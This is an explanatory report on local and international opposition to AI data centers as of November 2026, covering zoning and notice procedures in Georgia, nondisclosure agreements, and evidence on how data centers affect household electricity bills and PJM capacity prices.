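# Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States and abroad, as of November 2026

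## Data centers, and what was reported in November 2026

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. Companies are quickly building very large ones, and people who live nearby often object. Three news reports from November 2026 give some idea of how far the objections have spread.

On November 21, residents met in South Fulton, in metro Atlanta, to call for more say over the data centers being built in several counties, according to WSB-TV's *‘It’s just out of control’* (2026). They complained that officials make deals and rezone land before many neighbors know a project exists.

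On November 16, NPR, the US public radio network, aired Ruth Sherlock's *It's not just the U.S., the movement against data centers is global* (2026), a report on activists who learn tactics from allies around the world. On November 22, member stations published the text as *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (2026), with a photograph of an Amazon data center under construction in Cuarte, Spain.

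In *Scottsdale eyes data center rules even as big projects stay away*, Ryman (2026) reported for the television station ABC15 on November 26 that the city council of Scottsdale, Arizona, had directed its attorney to explore rules for large-scale data centers, although no big project had come to the city.

### What the buildings do, and how big they are

Data centers are older than the AI boom. Scottsdale has had two near its airport since around 2000, and city staff say they run much like a large office or warehouse and have never caused problems, according to Focal News' *Scottsdale Council Moves to Regulate Data Centers* (2026). A data center holds rows of computers, which turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so much of the rest of the building is cooling equipment. Most sites also have generators for power outages.

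AI companies need data centers both to train models and to run them, as Techstrong.it notes. To train a model, a company passes enormous quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, which can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so companies put them close together, which pushes builders toward huge single sites. Each answer from a finished model takes new computation, so more use requires more chips even if nobody trains a new model.

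The industry's word for a very large data center is "hyperscale." Kevin Burke, Scottsdale's senior director of economic development, put the city's existing sites at between 5 and 15 megawatts (MW) and the smallest of the new hyperscale ones at 200, as Focal News reported. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, like the wattage on a light bulb, and 200 of them are hard to picture. Homes make a better unit. Take 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year as a round figure for an American household:

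- 10,500 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 1.2 kilowatts per home, on average
- 200 MW = 200,000 kilowatts, and 200,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 167,000 homes

By the same calculation, Scottsdale's existing sites each match roughly 4,200 to 12,500 homes. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the data center draws its full 200 MW day and night, which few do, and that households use the national average, while those in a hot state like Arizona tend to use more. But the gap between the old buildings and the new ones, somewhere between 13-fold and 40-fold, doesn't depend on either assumption.

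In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expected 33.8 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) in 2027 across the 20 leading states and found about three-quarters of it already under construction. For 2028 they projected 62.2 GW of additions nationwide, the equivalent of 311 sites of 200 MW. Builders had not started construction on most of that, so local governments could still affect much of it.

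### Who builds, pays and rents

Some technology companies build their own data centers. Amazon, for example, planned a $6 billion project in King George County, Virginia. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition in the US, includes the project in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. In most of the disputes in that report, however, the applicant is a specialist developer or property company that few residents will have heard of, such as Tract, Diode Ventures or Provident Realty Advisors. Such a firm typically finds the land, applies for permission and arranges power, then sells the site or leases it to a technology company.

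DC Blox proposed a 50 MW data center near Richmond, Virginia, for $500 million, and Province Group proposed a 300 MW campus in Powhatan County for $3 billion. Both projects work out to $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, Scottsdale's hypothetical 200 MW site would cost $2 billion. Developers' figures often leave out the tenant's computers, so the full cost is probably higher.

Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data center operations. Data Center Watch counts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as hyperscalers; other lists include more companies. Fortune (2026) reported that on May 11, 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its projections of capital spending by the top six U.S. hyperscalers. Investment firms also take part. Starwood Capital Group, for example, was behind a $165 million proposal in Fairfax County, Virginia.

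A data center's builder, backer and customer are sometimes three different companies. According to a headline of November 2, 2026, which ran beside DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections*, the chipmaker Nvidia was in talks to backstop a campus that Nscale is developing for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Backstopping a project means promising to cover certain obligations if another party fails to.

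The eventual user of a data center may be unknown when officials vote on it. In Culpeper County, Virginia, the applicant for a $12 billion project was Culpeper Acquisitions, and outsiders could only guess that Google or Meta was behind it.

### Who decides

Local authorities make most of the permitting decisions for data centers in the United States. Data Center Watch argues that, as a result, even a White House that favors construction has limited control over local delays.

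An application usually goes first to the planning commission, in most places a panel of appointed residents. The commission studies the proposal, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, which elected officials can reject. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. In Oro Valley, Arizona, the commission recommended allowing some data centers by permit. The town council instead voted 7-0 on October 28, 2026, to ban standalone data centers, in a special session that lasted ten minutes, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now* (2026).

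The city council, or the county commission if the land is outside a city, holds the deciding vote. It also writes the zoning code and can make deals with developers over taxes and roads. A new council may also try to reopen its predecessor's decisions. King George County, Virginia, approved Amazon's project in December 2023, and within months a newly elected board of supervisors, as Virginia calls its county commissions, had voted to renegotiate the agreement.

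A development authority is a public body that works to attract business. It offers land, financing and tax breaks, but it doesn't control zoning. In Georgia, it often takes legal title to a property and leases it back to the company, which lowers the company's property tax. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, the port authority played a similar role and had the power to cancel a data center.

The utility separately decides how and when it can connect a site to the grid, and it builds the substation and power lines. Province Group won its vote in Powhatan County 3-2 in October 2024, but the campus still needed a new substation and power lines from the utility Dominion Energy. In Fairfax County, opponents of the Starwood project shifted their focus to the substation and lines after the county board gave the project initial approval.

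A state regulator, called a public service commission or public utility commission in most states, sets the rates that investor-owned utilities charge. These include any large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large customers meant to keep their costs off everyone else's bill. In many states the regulator also rules on new power plants and transmission lines. City-owned and cooperative utilities mostly set their own rates. A local council can reject a building but generally has no power over an investor-owned utility's rates, and the regulator generally can't reject the building. Someone worried about both noise and bills may have to attend two sets of hearings, run by different officials under different laws.

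### Four kinds of permission and refusal

If the zoning code does not allow a data center on a site, the developer needs a rezoning, a decision by the local government to change what owners may build there. Residents have the most leverage in these cases because elected officials have wide freedom to say no. Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed the authorities to refuse the rezoning.

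Under by-right approval, officials must approve a project that meets the written code, without a vote on its merits. This gives developers a reason to look for land where their projects qualify. After DC Blox withdrew its plan near Richmond, it returned in February 2025 with a smaller building on a part of the property that needed no rezoning. The county still had to approve the site plan, which shows where the building, roads and buffers go, but that review is normally narrower than one for a rezoning.

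A conditional use permit, which some places call a special use permit, lies between the two. The code allows the use in principle, but a council or board may refuse a particular project or attach conditions to it, usually after a public hearing. Draft rules from the City of Tucson (2026) take this approach and would require any data center over 50,000 square feet to get a "special exception" from the mayor and council.

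Local governments can also impose moratoriums or bans. A moratorium temporarily stops officials from accepting or approving applications, generally while they write rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) recorded a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031. Bans have no end date but may be limited in scope. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* cites Atlanta, which prohibits data centers in the Beltline Overlay District, a designated part of the city.

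### The tracker behind most of the numbers

Nearly every national figure on this opposition goes back to Data Center Watch, which calls itself a research project of 10a Labs and describes its work as objective and nonpartisan. 10a Labs is a private company. Fortune (2026) called it an AI security consultancy, and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) called it an AI intelligence firm. 10a Labs funds Data Center Watch, according to Exponent (2025). Miquel Vila, who analyzes supply chains and political risk at 10a Labs, maintains the project.

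The staff work from public material such as local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They count a project as blocked when officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition, and as delayed when it has fallen behind its original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. The first report warned against blaming opposition alone, since power supply, regulation and the market also hold projects up.

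Data Center Watch's briefings are free, as is its first report, which goes through its cases one by one, but it charges for its detailed later work. It priced its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. For the first quarter of 2026, it offered a ten-slide summary for direct purchase and an in-depth report with project-level data at a price on request, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. A business that sells analysis of political risk has some interest in the risk looking serious, and readers who haven't paid can't check what is on the newer lists. These are reasons to treat the totals with caution, though they don't show that the totals are wrong.

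### From the first count to November 2026

- July 2023: The port authority in Cascade Locks, Oregon, cancels a $100 million data center, a month after voters recalled two of its officials for supporting it. This is the earliest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first count.
- May 2024: Tract withdraws its $14 billion proposal in Arizona.
- November 2024: Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, remove every town council member who supported a data center that Amazon had proposed.
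- Spring 2025: Data Center Watch's first report is out, with findings that reach back two years.
- January to March 2026: The tracker records its highest quarterly count so far. Its report on the quarter also says that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.
- June 30, 2026: Santa Fe County, New Mexico, pauses new construction for 18 months.
- Summer 2026: Texas Governor Greg Abbott orders a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. By late September, New York has the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.
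- November 3, 2026: In the midterm elections, voters in dozens of cities approve restrictions or bans, as AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reported.
- November 6, 2026: Activists rally in London, Amsterdam, Vienna, Berlin and other cities, in what Turki (2026), in *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush*, called the first pan-European action of its kind. They want a freeze on new large data centers, according to Euronews' *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (2026).
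- November 21, 2026: Residents meet in South Fulton. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has by then promised a one-year moratorium.

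## How projects are approved, and why metro Atlanta residents feel unheard

People at the South Fulton meeting on November 21 complained mostly about timing. "We didn't know it was coming until it was too late," one resident told WSB-TV. Georgia law already requires rezoning signs and newspaper notices, but the people at the meeting thought these were not enough.

The most detailed account of the meeting is The Atlanta Focal's *South Fulton Residents Demand Voice in Data Center Deals* (2026). It is unsigned and overlaps heavily with the station's report, so its extra details deserve some caution. It names only one speaker, Wanda Mosley, whom the local news site Capital B Atlanta identifies as deputy policy director of the Black Voters Matter Fund. Mosley asked what the state could do to give residents relief from an "onslaught" of data centers. Others welcomed the governor-elect's promised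 one-year moratorium but called a year just a start. The group discussed a task force that would cover several districts and give residents a formal way to comment on projects across county lines. They also planned to press for stronger rules on public engagement before officials approve more projects. One man said he was already in a lawsuit with a developer and could spend only a limited amount of his own money on it. The Atlanta Focal tried but failed to reach one of the developers.

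Developers plan to build at least 20 data centers across southern Fulton County, six of them in the city of South Fulton, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *South Fulton debates economic gains, environmental costs of new data centers*. City officials held a town hall to explain the benefits and drawbacks, and dozens of people came. At another meeting, however, the mayor of nearby Palmetto was the only elected official in the room, WSB-TV reported.

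### From land option to building permit

To see when a resident could find out about a project, imagine a developer who wants 500 acres of farmland in a Georgia county.

The developer first buys an option, a right to purchase the land later at an agreed price. It then asks the county or its development authority about water, roads and taxes, often under a code name and a nondisclosure agreement that bars officials from revealing the project's owner or terms. Residents can learn almost nothing at this stage, when the plan is easiest to change because the developer has spent little and can still go elsewhere. Neighbors have a better chance of hearing early if the seller is a public body. FOX 5 Atlanta's *'Keep Haralson rural'* (2026) reported that officials in Haralson County made a $45 million deal to sell land that could host a data center, and that residents were fighting it by early September.

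Next, the developer applies for a rezoning or a special use permit. The application is a public record that normally shows the acreage, a site plan and the applicant's name, though not always the name of the data center's future user. Anyone can ask to see it, but they have to know it exists. Officials have some reason not to announce every inquiry. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Center Trends in Metro Atlanta and Considerations for Local Communities* cautions that a proposal does not guarantee that a project will go ahead.

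If a project is big enough, Georgia treats it as a "development of regional impact." The local government sends the details to a regional commission, which in metro Atlanta is the Atlanta Regional Commission. The commission collects comments from neighboring governments and state agencies on issues like traffic and water, and publishes its findings. Local officials must wait for this review before they vote, but they don't have to follow it. The process helps residents mainly by warning them early, since the filing can be the first public document to give figures for the size of the buildings and the water they need.

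Then comes the formal notice. Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law sets the minimum, and the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1405* (2022), which revised that law, lays out the timetable:

- The local government must publish a notice in a newspaper of general circulation at least 15 days, and at most 45 days, before the hearing. It must give the time, place and purpose.
- If someone other than the government has asked for a rezoning, the notice must also give the property's location and its present and proposed zoning.
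- In that case a sign must also stand in a conspicuous place on the property for at least 15 days before the hearing.

The copy of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack has the same 15-to-45-day window. The list doesn't include the future tenant or how many megawatts of power and gallons of water the project would use. Local governments may add their own requirements.

Douglas County, west of Atlanta, held a hearing on a data center on July 7, 2026. The law required the county to publish a newspaper notice between May 23 and June 22. Publishing on the last day would have given people about two weeks to see the notice, understand it and arrange to attend.

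At the hearing, each side must get at least ten minutes, shared among all its speakers, although many councils allow more. Some counties also seek advice from groups other than the planning commission. DeKalb County (2025) sent its proposed data center rules to five community councils, which are advisory groups of residents, before the planning commission considered them. In August 2025, two councils recommended denial and three wanted a delay. By October, one favored approval and four wanted more time. The county's planning staff recommended approval throughout.

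The elected council or commission then votes, which is the last chance for ordinary objections to stop the project. Opponents have 30 days to challenge the decision in court. As introduced, the 2022 bill also paused the project's proceedings during such a lawsuit, unless officials certified that a delay would put life or property in imminent peril. If the local government rejects a rezoning, it can consider the same property again after six months.

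The tax deal often follows the zoning vote. The development authority meets in public, so residents can learn what it is offering. Because the deal usually involves a bond issue, a judge has to validate it, and a resident may join the case. But the developer already has its zoning by then, so this is mostly a chance to contest the terms of the deal. County staff then check the plans against the code and issue permits to clear the land and build, without a hearing on whether the project is a good idea. If the project qualifies for by-right approval, neighbors may first learn of it when crews start clearing the land.

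### Lawful notice that people missed

Nothing reported from the November meeting suggests that officials in South Fulton broke the law. The complaint there was about notice that met the legal minimum. Under Georgia case law, a zoning decision is invalid if the required notice wasn't given, as explained in a 2017 ruling in *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County*. The state Supreme Court later took up the case. Kirk and Ajanaku's article on its decision, *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning Process Challenges*, describes a debate among practitioners over whether one hearing before a planning commission satisfies the law. Residents who suspect a mistake therefore need a lawyer quickly, and the man in South Fulton had already found out how much a lawyer costs.

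Residents have a good case that the notice didn't reach them. A newspaper notice reaches only people who read the legal advertisements, and a sign on a large rural site reaches only people who drive past it. Georgia's rules for an ordinary rezoning don't require a letter to the neighbors, though local rules may.

Paulding County shows that residents may not even get a posted sign. In June 2026, residents packed a commission meeting after learning about "Technology Park Overlay Districts," areas where the county adds zoning rules to the existing ones. Resident Shannon Utz told WSB-TV that in a typical rezoning every bordering property gets a certified letter, but with the overlay "none of the residents knew" (*Paulding County residents pack commission meeting to push back on data center*, 2026). Commissioner Sandy Kaecher replied that the county had begun working on data center information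 about a year and a half earlier and that nothing had come up overnight.

Both of them could be right, because the state requires a sign only when someone other than the local government asks for the rezoning. If the county proposed the overlay itself, it could work on the plan for 18 months, publish a newspaper notice, and comply with state law without putting up a sign or mailing a letter. Residents at the meeting argued that the information had been available, but only deep inside public documents.

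Georgia law entitles neighbors of a proposed data center, which may cover hundreds of acres, to 15 days' notice, but it requires much more warning for some other kinds of buildings. If a zoning decision would allow a halfway house or a drug treatment center, the local government must hold an additional hearing at least six months before it takes final action. The newspaper notice must be at least six column inches and can't run in the classified section.

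### Whether hearings changed anything

The Douglas County case is the best evidence that residents can influence a decision. *Douglas County data center sparks resident pushback* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the developer wanted to build on more than 700 acres in the west of the county, and that residents objected over noise, water and utility rates. WSB-TV's *Permit denied for new data center proposed near I-20 in Douglas County* (2026) reports that commissioners voted 4-1 to deny the permit after a packed meeting with speakers on both sides, and that the room cheered. One supporter had argued that the county needed the money to keep taxes down. Commissioner Mark Alcarez made a similar point after the vote, warning that the county was 25 years behind on its roads.

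The denial followed a noisy hearing, but that doesn't prove the objections caused it, and it affected only one project. According to the county, Douglas had eight data center buildings in operation, six under construction and eleven under permit review. The 17 buildings not yet in operation total about 6.4 million square feet, roughly two and a half times the space already in operation. Anyone who first heard about them in July had probably missed the decisive vote.

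In Marietta, a city in Cobb County, the planning commission voted 4-3, despite opposition, to recommend rezoning 10 acres on Delk Road, the site of a self-storage facility, for a 12 MW data center, which is small compared with a hyperscale campus. The developer's attorney, Parks Huff, said the location would limit latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, and was close to power and internet cables. Resident Susan Clark asked for a moratorium until people knew more, according to 95.5 WSB's *Residents push back as proposed Marietta data center moves forward* (2026). The city council approved the project 5-2, and council members have faced threats. But in July, 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026) reported that the city had stopped taking new applications for the rest of the year.

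The second round went better for residents. The city was considering a proposal to lift the moratorium and confine new data centers to heavily industrial areas. On November 12, after hearing from residents, the council reversed course and voted unanimously to keep the moratorium through December 31, 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). It also tabled the zoning changes, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). Several residents both thanked and criticized the council. One said the city should reach out to people without their having to ask. A council member conceded that people who feel unrepresented get angry even about decisions that are good for them.

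The extension was probably an easy concession. Mayor Steve Tumlin had already said large AI data centers aren't feasible in Marietta because the city lacks the electrical capacity.

DeKalb County officials postponed a vote on data center rules after a hearing where people shouted grievances and some were removed, Capital B Atlanta reported. Many speakers thought the draft rules still allowed huge buildings too close to homes and schools. In mid-2026 the commissioners extended a data center moratorium into early 2027.

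In Bartow County, by contrast, a billion-dollar project won approval for a 560-acre site in early November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Billion-dollar Bartow County data center plan sparks pushback from residents* (2026). Several residents told the station they opposed it. The city of Kingston, which has just over 700 people, wanted the revenue. The developer promises at least $2 million a year in taxes and fees, twice the city's budget, and a council offered that much money can listen carefully to every objection and still vote yes.

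The City of Atlanta had not settled its main data center dispute by late summer. Digital Realty, a data center company, proposed a $500 million building where the West End, Adair Park and Mechanicsville neighborhoods meet, and offered $10 million for community investment, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2026). More than 200 residents came to an April meeting, where their neighborhood planning unit, an advisory body, voted to recommend against a change that would allow a data center in Adair Park. *City Council must uphold commitment to data center ban in Atlanta* (2026), an opinion piece in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, urged the council to hold to that position.

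In August, a dozen residents took their objections to the Atlanta City Council. One, Norma Harris, wanted to know who was buying the land, who would develop it and how large the project would be. Council members proposed a task force that would hold at least six meetings and two public hearings before issuing a report (Abusaid, 2026, *Amid data center pushback, Atlanta council debates new task force*). The utilities committee approved a 23-member version (Edney, 2026, *Data center task force approved by Atlanta utilities committee*). City leaders were also considering strict new rules and an end to tax incentives for data centers (Proctor, 2026, *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns*).

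Officials do sometimes listen to residents. Douglas County refused a permit, and Marietta dropped a plan to reopen applications. In both places, people knew about the decision before officials made it, so South Fulton's complaint that people there did not know beforehand holds up better than the claim that officials never listen.

### Nondisclosure agreements

NDAs make that harder. They don't cancel the legal notice, but they can keep the public from learning anything useful until the notice appears.

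Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data center projects. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found them in at least 25 of 31 Virginia projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) described a review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states, which found that in most cases local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. In Wisconsin, officials signed NDAs for four of seven major projects, WPR reported. These samples are small, but each found NDAs in most of the projects.

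WSB-TV uncovered nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) between technology companies and governments in Georgia that blocked public access to information. Three of the largest companies then promised more transparency. Google asked for an NDA in Monroe County, according to 41NBC's *Google’s NDA request in Monroe County sparks privacy concerns*.

Some nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover much more than trade secrets. In Oklahoma, The Frontier found agreements that bar officials from revealing that talks are taking place, or even that an NDA exists. Some let the company sue the city to enforce them. In two Oklahoma towns, developers briefed members of public boards one or two at a time, which avoided the quorum that would have required an open meeting.

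A project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, illustrates how long nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) can delay public disclosure. State economic development officials signed NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. Members of the local board that negotiated the deal signed theirs in January 2026. The board approved the project on April 23 in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May, about 17 months after the first signatures. At a town hall for residents in June, the crowd booed when officials and company representatives said that an environmental study had found negligible effects but that they would not release it.

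The people who sign NDAs have serious reasons for doing so. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, says companies will not share their plans without one, and that the agreements let the state bring more people into the talks. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, cites securities law. The company is publicly traded, so a planned campus can count as inside information, and an NDA protects officials who might otherwise break insider trading rules unknowingly. Cummins also admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people."

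The securities argument explains secrecy before a project is public, but not why residents couldn't read an environmental study after the announcement. West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, attracted a $10 billion data center without signing any NDAs, which contradicts the claim that deals don't happen without them. The parish posted the land, water, power and tax agreements on its website, so residents can look up what it agreed to, though they still worry about water, noise and the tax incentives.

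Few governments have restricted nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) on data center projects. The clearest state limit is in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro banned them in August 2026, though only for agencies under the governor's control. Legislators have introduced bills in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio, among other states. A Utah bill would have let residents sue to void a prohibited agreement, but it stalled in the Senate when the session ended, according to the Better Utah Institute.

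Georgia also failed to pass a narrow bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 421* (2026), which would have barred local governments from signing NDAs that cover electricity or water use. Its sponsor, Senator RaShaun Kemp, was alarmed to learn that cities could sign such agreements, according to the Georgia Senate's *Sen. RaShaun Kemp Introduces Legislation to Address Data Center Transparency* (2026). The announcement said the bill would require governments to disclose electricity and water figures, but the text only banned contracts that prevent disclosure. It also left officials free to hide the buyer's name and the tax terms. The bill died on April 2, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026).

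Some of the change has come from companies. In March 2026, Microsoft became the first major technology firm to announce that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centers, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

A rule in Pima County, Arizona, addresses the South Fulton complaint more directly. NDAs there expire 90 days before any county body votes on a project, and officials must then disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. Companies can still negotiate in private at first, but residents get the details with six times Georgia's minimum notice.

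## Electricity demand and household bills

Opponents in Douglas County cited utility rates among their objections. A large data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills, and both have probably happened in the United States.

### How one customer changes everyone else's bill

A utility has to pay for its power plants, lines and substations however much electricity it sells. In a regulated state, it applies to the public service commission, which sets rates meant to cover those costs plus a profit on the money the utility has invested. A big new customer helps other customers if the utility has spare capacity, because the fixed costs are spread over more sales. If the utility has to build more, its costs rise, and other customers' bills depend on how much of the increase the new customer covers.

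In a hypothetical example, new equipment for data centers costs a utility $100 million a year, and 2 million households share any gap between that cost and what the data centers pay.

- If the data centers pay $80 million, the utility is $20 million short and each household pays $10 more a year.
- If they pay $120 million, the extra $20 million goes toward the rest of the grid and each household pays $10 less.
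- If they never open and pay nothing, each household pays $50 more.

A data center that closes after five years is nearly as bad for other electricity customers as one that never opens, because the power plants and lines built to serve it take decades to pay off.

Households also pay for the power itself. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all the power sold in that hour. A data center adds demand around the clock, so more expensive plants have to run, which also raises the price of the power households were already using. If the wholesale price rises by $1 per megawatt-hour (a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour), an average home using 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year pays $10.50 more, which is more than the $10 saving in the example. So data centers can pay more than the full cost of their equipment and still leave households slightly worse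 off.

Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling power. The grid operator forecasts peak demand and buys enough capacity to cover it, plus a reserve. Every winning plant, old or new, gets the same price, so a higher forecast can raise the price of all the capacity bought. Customers may also pay for capacity to serve data centers that have not been built.

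### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the country. PJM's capacity prices rose ninefold in the 2024 auction, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Market Design, Leadership Questioned After Recent Capacity Auction*, and have hit the legal maximum in all three auctions since.

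| Auction | Year covered, from June | Price per MW per day | Capacity against PJM's reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2026 | $329.17 | Met, with no excess |
| December 2025 | 2027 | $333.44 | 6,517 MW short |
| July 2026 | 2028 | $325 | 6,831 MW short |

The December 2025 shortfall was the first since the auction began in 2007, according to PJM. PJM bought 138,318 MW in July 2026 and missed its target again (PJM, 2026). The price fell slightly, but only because the price cap fell. PJM and the governors of its states agreed on a cap and a floor for four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, so recent prices probably understate how scarce capacity is.

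At a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, a home that needs 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest would account for about $30 a month in capacity costs. Utility Dive reported an estimate by Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. If the home's charge rose in proportion, it would have been about $2.50 in 2024. Utilities that supply themselves or have private contracts are not exposed to the auction price, according to Power Magazine.

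Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimates that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost of the July 2026 capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. Most of that is for future demand. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive.

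The monitor also attributed 9% of PJM's wholesale power price from January through July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to data centers (Utility Dive, 2026). That would be about $110 a year for the average home if the utility passed all of it on evenly. The estimate covers only the capacity market, not any effect on energy prices or transmission.

However, data centers don't explain the whole increase. PJM's wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion over the same months (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Slides from Monitoring Analytics (2026) on the first half of the year show energy costs up 47.7% and capacity costs up 207.1%. But energy is a much bigger part of the total, so it accounts for roughly 61% of the increase and capacity for about 34%. According to the slides, data centers caused only some of the rise in capacity costs.

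Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own grid model, so it has a financial interest in criticizing PJM's. Both explanations could be partly right, since data centers can raise the demand forecast while a badly designed auction makes the price react too sharply.

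High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants. In the July 2026 auction, only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a contract, while PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, points to obstacles outside the market that keep developers from building fast enough. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW by 2036. If new plants can't be built in time, customers mostly pay more for existing ones.

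The forecast may be too high. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's ratepayers, examined utilities' requests to add 32 GW of large loads to PJM's forecast for 2028. Those data centers would cost around $1 trillion, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, and the growth in PJM's region alone would match estimates for the whole country. A developer may ask several utilities for power but build only one site, which can inflate forecasts.

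State ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, November 19, 2026). They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

### The record of retail prices

Retail price data up to 2024 are much more favorable to data centers. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, a study by Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle Group, examines what drove prices in each state from 2019 to 2024. After inflation, prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank. The American Public Power Association says this link was among the most stable results in the regressions.

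That is a correlation, and it covers all kinds of electricity demand. Data center companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to address this problem by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways, so states with more miles in the plan later attracted more data centers. The planners did not choose the routes based on today's electricity prices. If those states also have lower prices, after adjusting for population and economic output, the data centers are a plausible cause.

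Watten and Blanford, who work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from utilities, found that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that data centers cut the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but that figure relies on an estimate for the whole period since 2015. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the cut about 3%. Simpler regressions that compare changes within a state or region, without the highway plan, show almost no effect. The estimates would also be biased if the highway plan were related to power prices other than through data centers, for example because flat country suits both roads and cheap power lines. The study is fairly good evidence that data centers hadn't raised average rates by 2024, but weaker evidence for the size of any saving.

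Data centers use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, yet residential rates there rose about as much as the national average. California added few data centers relative to its size, but its average electricity prices rose nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs.

Studies of smaller areas have also found little effect from data centers. The Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) looked for bill increases by ZIP code and called the evidence "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude." *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in retail rates. In California, Energy Analytics linked the arrival of data centers to an extra $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour in congestion costs at individual points on the grid, such as substations. Utilities average their costs over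 a large territory, so a data center's neighbors may see hardly any of a local increase on their bills.

Prices have risen faster since these studies' main period. Latitude Media reported that residential rates rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. The studies' reassuring results end just before this increase, though the increase doesn't show that data centers were responsible. Researchers at Columbia University also found that real rates fell in places with fast-growing demand, but one of the researchers, Robin Millican, warned that this outcome "is not automatic."

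### Why the studies disagree

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimated that data centers had already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% nationwide, and by about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. The economists, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, built an hourly model of the country's coal, gas and oil plants, then removed the data centers' demand to work out which plants the grid would no longer have needed.

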